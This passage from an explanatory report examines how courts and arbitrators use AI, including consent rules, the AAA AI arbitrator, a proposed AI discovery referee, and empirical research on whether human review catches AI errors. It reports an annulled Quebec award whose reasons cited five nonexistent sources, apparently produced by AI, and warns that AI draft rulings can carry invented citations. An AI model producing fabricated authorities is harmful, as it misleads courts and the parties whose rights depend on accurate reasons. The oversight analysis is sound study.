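If the log shows that the judge used the tool, the party who objected should not have to prove that it changed the result. Proving this would be nearly impossible, so requiring it would let the court ignore the refusal. A different judge should decide the case again, where possible on the existing papers and recordings, so that the other side does not have to pay for a second hearing.

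### A ban or a human appeal instead

A ban, unlike an opt-out, protects people who do not know that the court uses AI. It also leaves the parties no opt-out to use tactically, and no tenant has to choose between speed and a human reader. If a legal system considers a use of AI wrong in every case, as with risk scores in the Indian draft, it would be strange to protect only the people who object.

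A ban on AI summaries and drafts takes too much choice away from litigants. The tenant waiting for a deposit may be content with an AI summary and a decision in 4 weeks. A ban that frees people from having to accept AI can also prevent them from choosing it, as a California bill shows. In January 2026 the state Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys* (2026) points out that the bill, as then drafted, would have kept California arbitrations from using the AI arbitrator offered by the American Arbitration Association. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* notes that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could also conflict with federal law.

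Bans also need a clear line between AI that helps a judge and AI that replaces one, and Gascón Inchausti considers that line blurred. An opt-out can work even if the line is somewhat vague, because a litigant who is unsure whether a tool "assists" or "decides" can refuse it. A judge who misreads a ban may have to redo the case, and Gascón Inchausti thinks decisions made under the possible influence of a prohibited system should be void.

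Under a right of appeal to a human, the court uses AI first, and the losing party can then ask a judge to decide. Council of Europe guidelines on online dispute resolution in courts recommend such a review wherever national law allows purely automated decisions. People who are satisfied with the result do not need a review, and those who appeal know what they are objecting to. A party who opts out beforehand, however, has to predict whether the tool will make a mistake.

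Allowing appeals to a human is not always faster than allowing opt-outs. In the tenancy court, each refusal adds 12 weeks. If a human appeal also takes 16 weeks, each appeal adds 16, because the 4 weeks spent on the AI decision have already passed. With 20 refusals in every 100 cases, opt-outs would add 240 weeks in total, so appeals would save time only if there were fewer than 15. The tenant facing eviction would still have the same reason to delay, unless the AI decision took effect while the appeal was pending. That would stop the delay, but a tenant who later won the appeal might already have lost the flat.

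An appeal can also cost more than a refusal. The injured driver can refuse a tool that calculates compensation without hiring anyone, but may need an expert who understands the tool to challenge its figure. Gascón Inchausti warns that this expense can undermine equality between the parties. An appeal would avoid that burden only if the judge decided the case afresh on the evidence. Many ordinary appeals don't work this way, because appeal judges often defer to the first judge's findings of fact. If those findings came from an AI summary that gave the maintenance log half a sentence, the owner needs an appeal judge who works from the log rather than the summary.

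## Agreeing to let AI propose or make a decision

An opt-in keeps the AI tool out of a case until both sides agree to it. If the bakery owner never answers the court's letter about AI, the tool stays out, whereas under an opt-out it would remain in use.

This approach began in arbitration, partly because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement rather than from public office. The parties can usually choose both the arbitrator and the procedure. Milo concludes that they can also agree to give AI a substantive part in resolving their dispute, as long as the process is transparent and their consent is informed. Arbitration also had practical advantages, since a private provider can offer a new procedure without waiting for a legislature and may have an archive of past awards to train a system on.

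### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a leading US arbitration provider, opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, but a human arbitrator signs every award. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that the claims must be of low value and free of complex issues. In a webinar that Mayer Brown (2025) summarised, an association official explained that cases on documents alone avoid questions of witness credibility.

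The oven dispute would not qualify, because it concerns the sale of equipment and depends on what the engineer says. Suppose instead that the owner claims $20,000 from the builder who fitted out the bakery because the ventilation does not match the drawings, and all the evidence is in writing.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the owner agrees to the procedure on an online platform and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder then has ten business days to agree. If the builder refuses and their contract calls for arbitration by the association, the case moves to the association's ordinary procedure and the owner gets the $2,500 back.

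Under the American Arbitration Association's original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable began when the builder responded or the deadline for responding passed. Read literally, this let a case start against a builder who had ignored the notice, although the association has always said both parties must agree. Since February 2026, the timetable has started only after the builder agrees.

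The owner then has ten business days to file arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the builder has ten to answer, and the owner has ten more to reply. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions, so a builder who raised a defence in the brief first response must repeat it there.

The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summary. It then produces an overview of the case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator. If the overview left out an inspection report, the owner would see the gap before anyone decided the case. In LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), Bridget McCormack, the association's head, contrasts this with ordinary disputes, where parties often feel that nobody understood their main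 arguments. Being able to check the summary is an advantage over a court summary that the parties never see. However, an accurate summary does not show how much weight the system will give the inspection report.

From this point on, the parties cannot follow the work. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's roster, and the arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest. The AI first summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyzes those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analyses. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the analyses nor the draft.

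The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The association says on its website that only the human arbitrator decides the case. It is more candid in its rules, under which the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The arbitrator can guide the analyses, but the system proposes the answer, whereas Reynolds, the South African arbitrator, told his assistant what to write.

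The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting errors. But under the rules, neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything connected with the case, and the parties promise not to call either of them to testify. Arbitrators commonly have such protection, but it matters more here because careful human review is a large part of what the parties agreed to, and a party who suspects that the arbitrator barely reviewed the award before signing it has little chance of finding out. Parties who are unsure about the system can agree at the start that the award will be advisory only.

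### No awards by March 2026

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, four months after launch, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. No later count appears to be public. Once a dispute has begun, the parties often distrust each other's suggestions, and the side that expects to lose has little reason to want a quick decision.

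The association nevertheless advertises "early results" of 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. It published the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they reflect how the system performed in tests rather than outcomes for real parties.

According to Bloomberg Government, the association has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50% and about twice the advertised improvement. Even 45 days looks optimistic under the rules, because if the parties use all their time, the response, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the comment stage. Parties who file early could finish much sooner.

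As with the drafting tool in Los Angeles, a better test of the human review would be how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft award.

### A judge's proposal for discovery disputes

Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge, wants to try something similar in court. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) described having about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time. A federal judge may have about 350 cases and several clerks. In Schwartz's previous department, parties waited more than four months for the first available date to argue a motion.

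*The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) proposes using AI for disputes over discovery, the documents and answers that each side must give the other before trial. One motion can involve hundreds of requests. Both sides would first agree to the process and its terms. The AI would then receive the complaint and the papers a judge would normally read, including the motion, the opposition and the reply. It could use only facts from that record and legal sources that people can check.

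The system would write a proposed ruling, with reasons, on each request. Both sides would receive exactly what it wrote, and either could object to any part. The judge would decide the contested points independently. Suppose the supplier in the oven case objects to 200 requests and the AI proposes a ruling on each. If the parties contest only eight of those rulings, the judge decides eight questions instead of 200.

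Schwartz would limit the process to parties with lawyers and roughly equal capacity, because it relies on both sides to find mistakes. She would also have a human judge decide on the harshest penalties for discovery abuse, such as terminating sanctions, which can end a party's case. The technology would need to be built and tested for the task.

The association's arbitrator reviews the whole draft, which the parties never see. Under Schwartz's plan, the parties see the whole draft and the judge reviews only what they contest. Her plan is more open, but she acknowledges a difficulty with it. Under California's rule 10.430, court policies must require staff and judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material and correct its errors. If a judge had to verify all 200 rulings before the parties saw them, the judge would in effect have to decide the motion first, and most of the plan's benefit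 would be lost.

She suggests that testing the system beforehand, letting both sides look for errors and having a judge decide any objection could together count as reasonable steps. If not, she thinks the rule may need to change. She also addresses the ethics rule that a judge may not "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter", arguing that the judge would decide everything the parties still disputed.

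That answer is convincing for most uncontested rulings, because parties can already settle a discovery dispute, and a ruling that both accept is much like a settlement. It is weaker for false citations. A lawyer may not object to a ruling because objecting would cost more than the documents are worth, and any invented case it cites would then end up in a court order. Court staff could check the citations in uncontested rulings without deciding each request again, which would take far less time than handling the full motion. The judge should also look at any ruling that affects someone outside the lawsuit, such as an employee whose medical records the supplier wants, because that person has not agreed to the ruling or to the use of AI.

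### Two older consent rules

California has long let parties replace the judge with another person. Under section 638 of its Code of Civil Procedure, they can agree to send some or all of the issues to a referee, often a retired judge whom they pay. If they give the referee the whole case, the referee's decision stands as the court's. Schwartz points out that this goes considerably further than her proposal, which lets a party ask for the judge even after seeing the AI's ruling.

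The comparison does not settle whether AI may act as a referee. Parties who choose a retired judge can check the judge's record and object to a conflict of interest, and the law assumes that the referee is human. Schwartz calls the reference procedure only a model, and does not argue that section 639, which covers references without the parties' consent, authorises an AI referee. Section 638 also lets parties agree to a reference in a contract or lease signed long before any dispute, so it is a poor guide to obtaining free consent.

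The federal rule on magistrate judges is better. District judges, whom the president appoints for life, appoint magistrate judges for fixed terms. A magistrate judge can try a civil case and enter the final judgment only if the parties consent. Section 636(c) of title 28 of the United States Code requires a judge who reminds the parties of this option to also tell them that they may withhold consent "without adverse substantive consequences". Rule 73 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judges learn how a party answered the clerk's notice about this option only if all parties have consented.

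A court that offers an AI referee could copy both protections. The secrecy is especially useful because a refusal gives the judge more work. If the judge knew the supplier had refused, the supplier might worry about annoying the person who would later decide the case.

The protection is imperfect because the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, in *Roell v. Withrow* (2003) that parties can consent to a magistrate judge through their conduct, by taking part without objecting. Courts should not extend this rule to AI. It may be fair to someone in a courtroom who can see who is presiding, but a litigant may go through a whole case without noticing the software.

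### When an arbitrator uses AI without asking

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant against a video game company asked a federal court in California to overturn an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had combined claims without consent and used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. In December 2025 the court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government, because it raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake was under $75,000. The court therefore did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they would justify overturning the award.

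In Canada, the Quebec Superior Court did reach that question four months later in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body for 23 months in which it received no payment. The parties chose an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the care home's side had 90 days to give notice of the dispute but gave it nearly three years after the health body's final refusal to pay.

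Judge Martin Sheehan could not overturn the award merely for a legal error. He rejected the argument that the result was contrary to public policy. He also noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, so the arbitrator may have been right.

The arbitrator's reasons relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier award, none of which existed. Sheehan concluded, without needing an expert witness, that the arbitrator had probably handed his decision to AI. He held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide, and that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. On 22 April 2026 he set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

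Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. The judgment does not ban AI. Sheehan wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or on a minor issue, and he accepted research assistants and help with translation.

His finding goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Five invented sources strongly suggest that the arbitrator used AI and checked nothing, but the arbitrator could have decided at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting authorities. Sheehan's point about reasons is stronger because it applies in either case. An arbitrator who had looked for the three decisions would have found that they did not exist, and might have reconsidered.

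Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI when there are no obvious mistakes. Nobody has a good answer, but a party who agrees to AI beforehand at least knows that it played a part.

American parties might not get the same result. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets a court overturn an award for only a few reasons, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn one. A party could still argue, as LaPaglia did, that an arbitrator who lets AI decide exceeds their powers.

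### Whom California's SB 574 binds

California's Senate Bill 574 addresses the same problem, but reports disagree about whom it covers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote that the version the state Senate passed in January 2026 bars judges from delegating decisions to AI. The wording printed in Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* covers arbitrators, who "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI and take responsibility for the whole award. An early version that Law360 quotes would also require arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence their decisions.

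Judges were added to the bill later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, lists judicial officers as well as attorneys and arbitrators in its subject line, but that line does not show what judges would have to do. When the bill reached the governor, Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* described it as setting requirements for attorneys and arbitrators, and reported that both chambers had passed it unanimously.

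Governor Gavin Newsom appears to have signed SB 574. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that the laws he signed on 30 September included limits on AI in legal practice, which is the bill's subject. California laws signed in September normally take effect on 1 January.

If the ban on delegation survived the last amendments, it could keep the AI arbitrator out of California. The association could argue that it isn't delegating decisions because its human arbitrators make them. Its own rules make this hard to maintain, because a "preliminary decision" looks like part of the decision-making process. The quoted ban also has no exception for parties who consent. The association might do better to challenge the law. Horton told Bloomberg Government that US Supreme Court precedent stops states from interfering with the fundamental attributes of arbitration, so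 a complete ban might conflict with federal law. The association might pay for that lawsuit, though the bakery owner and the builder probably wouldn't over $20,000.

A narrower law would suit the problem better. California could forbid secret delegation to AI, which LaPaglia alleged and Sheehan found, and still let informed parties choose an AI draft.

### Consent in the small print

The association expects to extend its AI arbitrator to consumer and employment cases, where many people agree to arbitration without noticing. According to Quinn Emanuel, parties can agree to use the AI arbitrator before or after a dispute arises. A phone company or employer could therefore include that agreement in a standard contract.

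American law would probably treat the customer's acceptance as consent. The Federal Arbitration Act makes an arbitration clause enforceable unless the customer has a defence that would apply to any contract, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court enforced one from a standard mobile phone contract. A customer might avoid an AI clause by showing that the company gave no reasonable notice of it, or that its terms were too one-sided to enforce.

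Under the association's current rules, a respondent who does not agree to the AI procedure gets the ordinary one. This option is mainly for respondents, but in consumer disputes the customer is often the one who files. The rules do not make clear what happens to a customer who refuses the AI procedure when the contract specifically requires it.

Such a clause reflects very little real choice. People accept it before they know what the dispute will be about, how the system works or whether their best evidence will be a conversation that nobody wrote down. They often cannot get the phone or the job without accepting it. Under the magistrate-judge rule, parties decide whether to consent once there is a case, and they are protected if they refuse. Schwartz would exclude unequal parties altogether.

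Large companies may also gain an advantage from the association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator to predict an outcome from one side's papers. A company with hundreds of similar claims could learn which arguments work on the system that will later draft the awards. A customer with one claim has less to gain from practising. Worker-side lawyers already regard employment arbitration as tilted towards employers, according to Bloomberg Government, and the simulator could tilt it further.

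The fair solution is to ask again after the dispute arises and let either side choose, at no extra cost, an arbitrator who works without an AI draft. Some customers would accept the AI, because for a $300 claim that no lawyer will take, a cheap decision within weeks may be better than any alternative. The current $2,500 fee would have to fall a lot first.

### An award that no human signs

Parties could also agree to let AI decide alone. Nobody knows whether American courts would enforce the result. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. But she questioned whether an AI award would qualify if no human signed off on it.

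The Act does not define arbitration or say that an arbitrator must be human, so two companies that knowingly chose a machine could fairly ask a court to respect their contract. But Congress wrote the Act with people in mind. The Act lets arbitrators summon witnesses, and it lets a court overturn an award if the arbitrators were "guilty of misconduct", a phrase that is hard to apply to software. If courts accepted machine-only awards, the losing party would have few ways to challenge one. It could not easily claim that the machine had exceeded its powers if the contract let the machine decide everything.

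If a court refused to treat a machine-only decision as arbitration, the winner could still try to enforce the parties' agreement as an ordinary contract. Businesses sometimes agree to accept a price set by an independent expert, and a court can enforce that promise in the same way. This would probably be slower than confirming an arbitration award, and the loser could raise the usual contract defences, for example that the other side had misled it about how the system worked.

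The obvious way to reduce the legal risk is to have a human sign the award, which takes little effort if the signer does not read the file. A court that sees only a signed award with sensible reasons could not easily tell whether the signer had read the file.

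## Whether human review catches AI errors

Most rules on AI in legal proceedings assume that the person who signs an award or ruling, and so takes responsibility for it, will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on risk scores, because court and police records later show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. There are no comparable records for checking whether a draft ruling was right.

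Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research, most of it American and published between 2010 and 2025. They concluded that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and found no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. The review does not cover draft rulings, so it is weaker evidence about them. A judge who sees a score still has to read the file to reach a decision, but a draft already contains a decision and its reasons, so a busy judge can skip the reading that would have exposed a mistake.

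### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias can lead a judge to adopt a false statement because the AI wrote it. In the oven case, that could be a finding that the bakery never cleaned the oven. It can also lead the judge to overlook something the AI left out, such as the owner's maintenance log. Omissions are harder to catch because the draft contains no false sentence to raise suspicion.

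Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject AI output that is correct, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. A judge who once found an invented case in an AI draft may distrust the next draft and replace a correct account of the law with a wrong one. Training that presents only examples of serious AI errors could make this more common.

How often people accept AI output does not show whether they judge it correctly. A judge who accepts 95 of 100 drafts may be doing well if 95 are sound, but has accepted at least 15 flawed drafts if only 80 are. Researchers also need an independent way to tell which outputs were right.

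In laboratory experiments, people have tended to rely too little on algorithmic risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who received the advice predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. However, none of these participants was deciding whether a real person went to jail.

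### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on real judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail.

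*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Whether the judge saw the algorithm's score was essentially random, because the court numbered cases in the order they arrived. The researchers calculated the algorithm's recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with the decisions of judges who had not seen it.

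The decisions of judges who saw the recommendation matched it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see it. The recommendation therefore had some influence, both toward and away from cash bail. When it favoured cash bail, judges who saw it set cash bail in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for those who did not. When it favoured a signature bond, judges who saw it set cash bail in 11% of cases, compared with 15% for those who did not.

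It is harder to find out whether these changes improved the decisions. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done under a signature bond.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare how often judges set cash bail needlessly with and without the score, even though no one knows how many defendants would cause no trouble if released. The share of such defendants should be about the same in both groups. If it is N out of every 100, and judges release 55 of these people without the score and 57 with it, then they set cash bail needlessly for N minus 55 people without the score and N minus 57 with it. Judges with the score therefore set needless bail for two fewer people per 100 defendants,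 whatever N is.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not change their overall rate of mistakes. The score alone did worse than the judges at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, and it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse.

In Dane County, judges who saw the score made better decisions than following the score alone would have produced, so their review was useful. But they did no better than judges who had not seen the score. A court that only compares reviewed AI output with unreviewed output could conclude that its reviewers are effective without noticing that the AI had not improved decisions.

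One county's trial cannot rule out a small benefit, and judges elsewhere may react differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can shift the measured effect of a score.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in a larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties. The judges held no hearing at this stage and based their decisions on the charges, a police officer's sworn account, any criminal history they looked up and, in a random selection of cases, the score.

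Seeing the score changed some decisions, but Utah judges still overruled most of its recommendations to release defendants without cash bail. They set cash bail in about 72% of these cases, compared with about 80% for judges who had not seen the score.

When judges did not see the score, they set cash bail for many people whom it would have released, and they may have had good reasons. Of those people, 14.0% had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the score favoured releasing. The judges apparently picked out a somewhat riskier group, although 86% of that group had no new arrest or citation. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw rates do not show whether the judges or the score were right, because nobody knows what would have happened under the other decision.

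### Judges who overrule well and judges who overrule badly

Studies without random assignment make risk scores look more useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. If 40% of defendants went to jail without a tool, 37% lower odds would mean about 30% went to jail with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a score may well change its bail policy at the same time, and researchers could then mistake the policy's effect for the score's.

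Other studies look at when judges depart from the advice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac examined a tool that recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges often overruled it, and the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice alone would explain. The tool's influence also shrank over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were gradually deferring to it more. They may have learned the tool's limits or just stopped paying attention to it.

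Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. With only 62 judges, the evidence is suggestive at best. If the finding holds up, a rule that lets every judge overrule the AI for any reason will improve decisions in some courtrooms and worsen them in others.

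### When the AI may be the better judge

Relying on human review assumes that the reviewer knows better than the AI when they disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues gave some reason to doubt this in 2018, when they trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the model could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. This differs from the Dane County result partly because the tools differ. The Public Safety Assessment adds up a few points from a defendant's record, while Kleinberg's model could find more complicated patterns.

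Bail decisions under New York law depend on a prediction, whereas *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a language model on legal judgment. It used an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The participants decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether the conviction required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

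The experiment had four versions. In two, an earlier decision supported the conviction, and in the other two it supported reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran gave each version 25 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The longest documents exceeded the model's limits, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

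GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91% of the students and only about 40% of the judges. Overall, GPT-4o responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Three of them gave reasons that contradicted their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

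In a follow-up using a more ordinary case, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated with GPT-5 an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. The victim's pain and suffering damages came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges' decisions.

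Posner and Saran doubt that these results make the AI the better judge. They point out that GPT-4o decided like the law students in the war crimes study, and that few people would want law students to replace judges. Legal realists have long held that judges sometimes depart from the rules because applying them would be unjust, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public support. If that is right, always following the rules could be a defect. Posner and Saran see no objective standard for settling the matter.

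The comparison with students is less conclusive than suggested. A student might be better than a judge at applying one precedent to a fixed set of papers but much worse at assessing a witness or running a trial, and court AI is often given only the first task.

Their objections to the scoring are more convincing. The precedent in the war crimes case was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. In some versions of the accident case, judges had to use South Dakota's test, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment treated the state where both people lived as the only right answer, but the answer under that test is arguable. Many judges also seemed unwilling to apply the cap to a badly injured woman. They applied it in 31% of decisions, although the law called for it in 46%, and the shortfall was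 about twice as large under South Dakota's flexible test as under Wyoming's fixed rule.

That explanation does not account for every departure. Wyoming's rule requires judges to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, without weighing other factors. Yet when the accident happened in Kansas and the victim was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges given that version of the case applied Kansas law. Based on the published figures, only about three judges received that version, so chance may explain the result. All the judges in the experiment also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

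Both experiments are relevant to human review of AI output, although neither asked judges to do it. If judges had replaced GPT-5's answers with the ones they reached unaided, the error rate by the experiment's standard would have risen from zero to 48%. A legal realist could count some of those changes as corrections, so a court has to define an error before it can measure how well its reviewers catch them.

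Research on AI-assisted drafting has often measured outcomes other than whether reviewers catch errors. Posner and Saran summarise a 2025 experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students used newer AI tools for tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. The students' productivity gains ranged from about 30% to more than 100%, but these figures don't measure how well a lawyer or judge would spot a mistake in a finished draft. To test that directly, researchers could give lawyers and judges drafts with known errors and count how many remain after review.

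### How review can add errors

Some simple arithmetic shows when review helps. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part covers the AI errors that the reviewer misses. The second covers the errors that the reviewer adds.

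In an invented example, an AI writes 10,000 drafts and gets 5% of them (e) wrong, or 500. The reviewer fixes 60% of those (c), or 300, and misses the other 200. The reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts (w), or 95. That leaves 295 wrong drafts, or 2.95%, so review reduces the number of errors by about two fifths.

Now suppose the same reviewer checks a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time. In 10,000 drafts, the AI makes 100 errors, of which the reviewer fixes 60 and misses 40. But the reviewer also introduces errors into 99 of the 9,900 correct drafts. The total is 139 errors, or 1.39%, compared with 100 without review. This reviewer reduces total errors only if the AI's error rate is above about 1.6%.

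| AI error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs spoiled (w) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.39% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.09% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.90% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches nine in ten of its errors but spoils one in a hundred correct drafts does slightly more harm than good. A reviewer who catches only one error in five but rarely spoils a correct draft does some good. Courts that use very accurate tools should therefore worry at least as much about needless changes as about missed errors, but most rules on human oversight concentrate on the latter.

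The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, and that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. It also assumes a fixed catch rate, which is doubtful. A judge who has just approved 99 good drafts will probably read the next one less closely, and a better model's remaining errors may be the hardest to see. If the catch rate fell to 30% in the second example, the final error rate would rise to 1.69%.

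Accuracy also leaves out how much each error matters. A wrong finding on bail can put someone in jail, which is far more serious than a wrong page number. Ben-Michael and colleagues account for such differences by weighting needless cash bail differently from a mistaken release. Suppose, similarly, that an AI error does five times as much harm as one made by the reviewer. In the second example, the 100 AI errors would count as 500 without review. With review, the remaining 40 would count as 200 and the reviewer's own errors as 99, for a total of 299. Review would then be well worthwhile, even though it increases the number of errors.

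AI errors might deserve the heavier weight because they can repeat. In the accident experiment, an older model, GPT-4.1, followed the law in 50% of runs, always applying South Dakota's test correctly and never applying Wyoming's rule correctly. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have got every such case wrong. The judges' departures from the law were more scattered. A reviewer who notices a repeated error can also report it, and one correction to the system then protects litigants whose cases the reviewer never sees. The formula does not count this benefit.

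Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that. Some defendants will commit another crime with or without cash bail, and bail may make others more likely to do so. A judge who rejects an accurate high score for a defendant in either group may be right, but a simple count of errors would show the judge wrongly changing a correct output.

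### Deciding before seeing the draft

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is for judges to write down a provisional view on each issue before opening the AI's draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments which found that judges are prone to anchoring, in which an early number or suggestion pulls the final decision towards it. They also cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a prosecutor's recommendation can have that much influence, a well-written AI draft probably can too.

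However, deciding before seeing the AI draft could also lead judges to reject more drafts that are right. The same body of research has found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and a judge who has written down a view may defend it against a correct draft. A court could reduce this risk by asking the judge to name the document or authority that settles any disagreement, whether the judge keeps the original view or accepts the draft. The larger drawback is the time the judge needs to read the file first. That time is reasonable for a ruling on who wins but would be wasted on a chronology or a list of exhibits.

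### Links to the source

Software can link each statement in a draft to the page that supports it. The reviewer can then check a quotation in seconds and is less likely to change a statement that was right. Links should therefore improve both c and w, at least for statements that someone can look up.

The evidence so far is modest. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains Chinese court judgments and links its explanations to the original passages. Sixteen people without legal training used both the tool and an ordinary PDF. With the tool, they worked faster, found the task less tiring and felt they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ between the two.

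The gap between how well informed participants felt and how they scored is concerning, because a reviewer who feels well informed may stop checking too soon. But 16 people are too few to detect a moderate improvement, and Chen and colleagues tested comprehension, not the ability to catch errors. Judges and lawyers might also use the links differently.

The draft's links lead only to documents it cites, so the judge could miss one that it ignores. A list of every document in the file that the draft doesn't cite would be easy to add. The maintenance log would appear on that list, and the judge could open the log and decide whether it matters.

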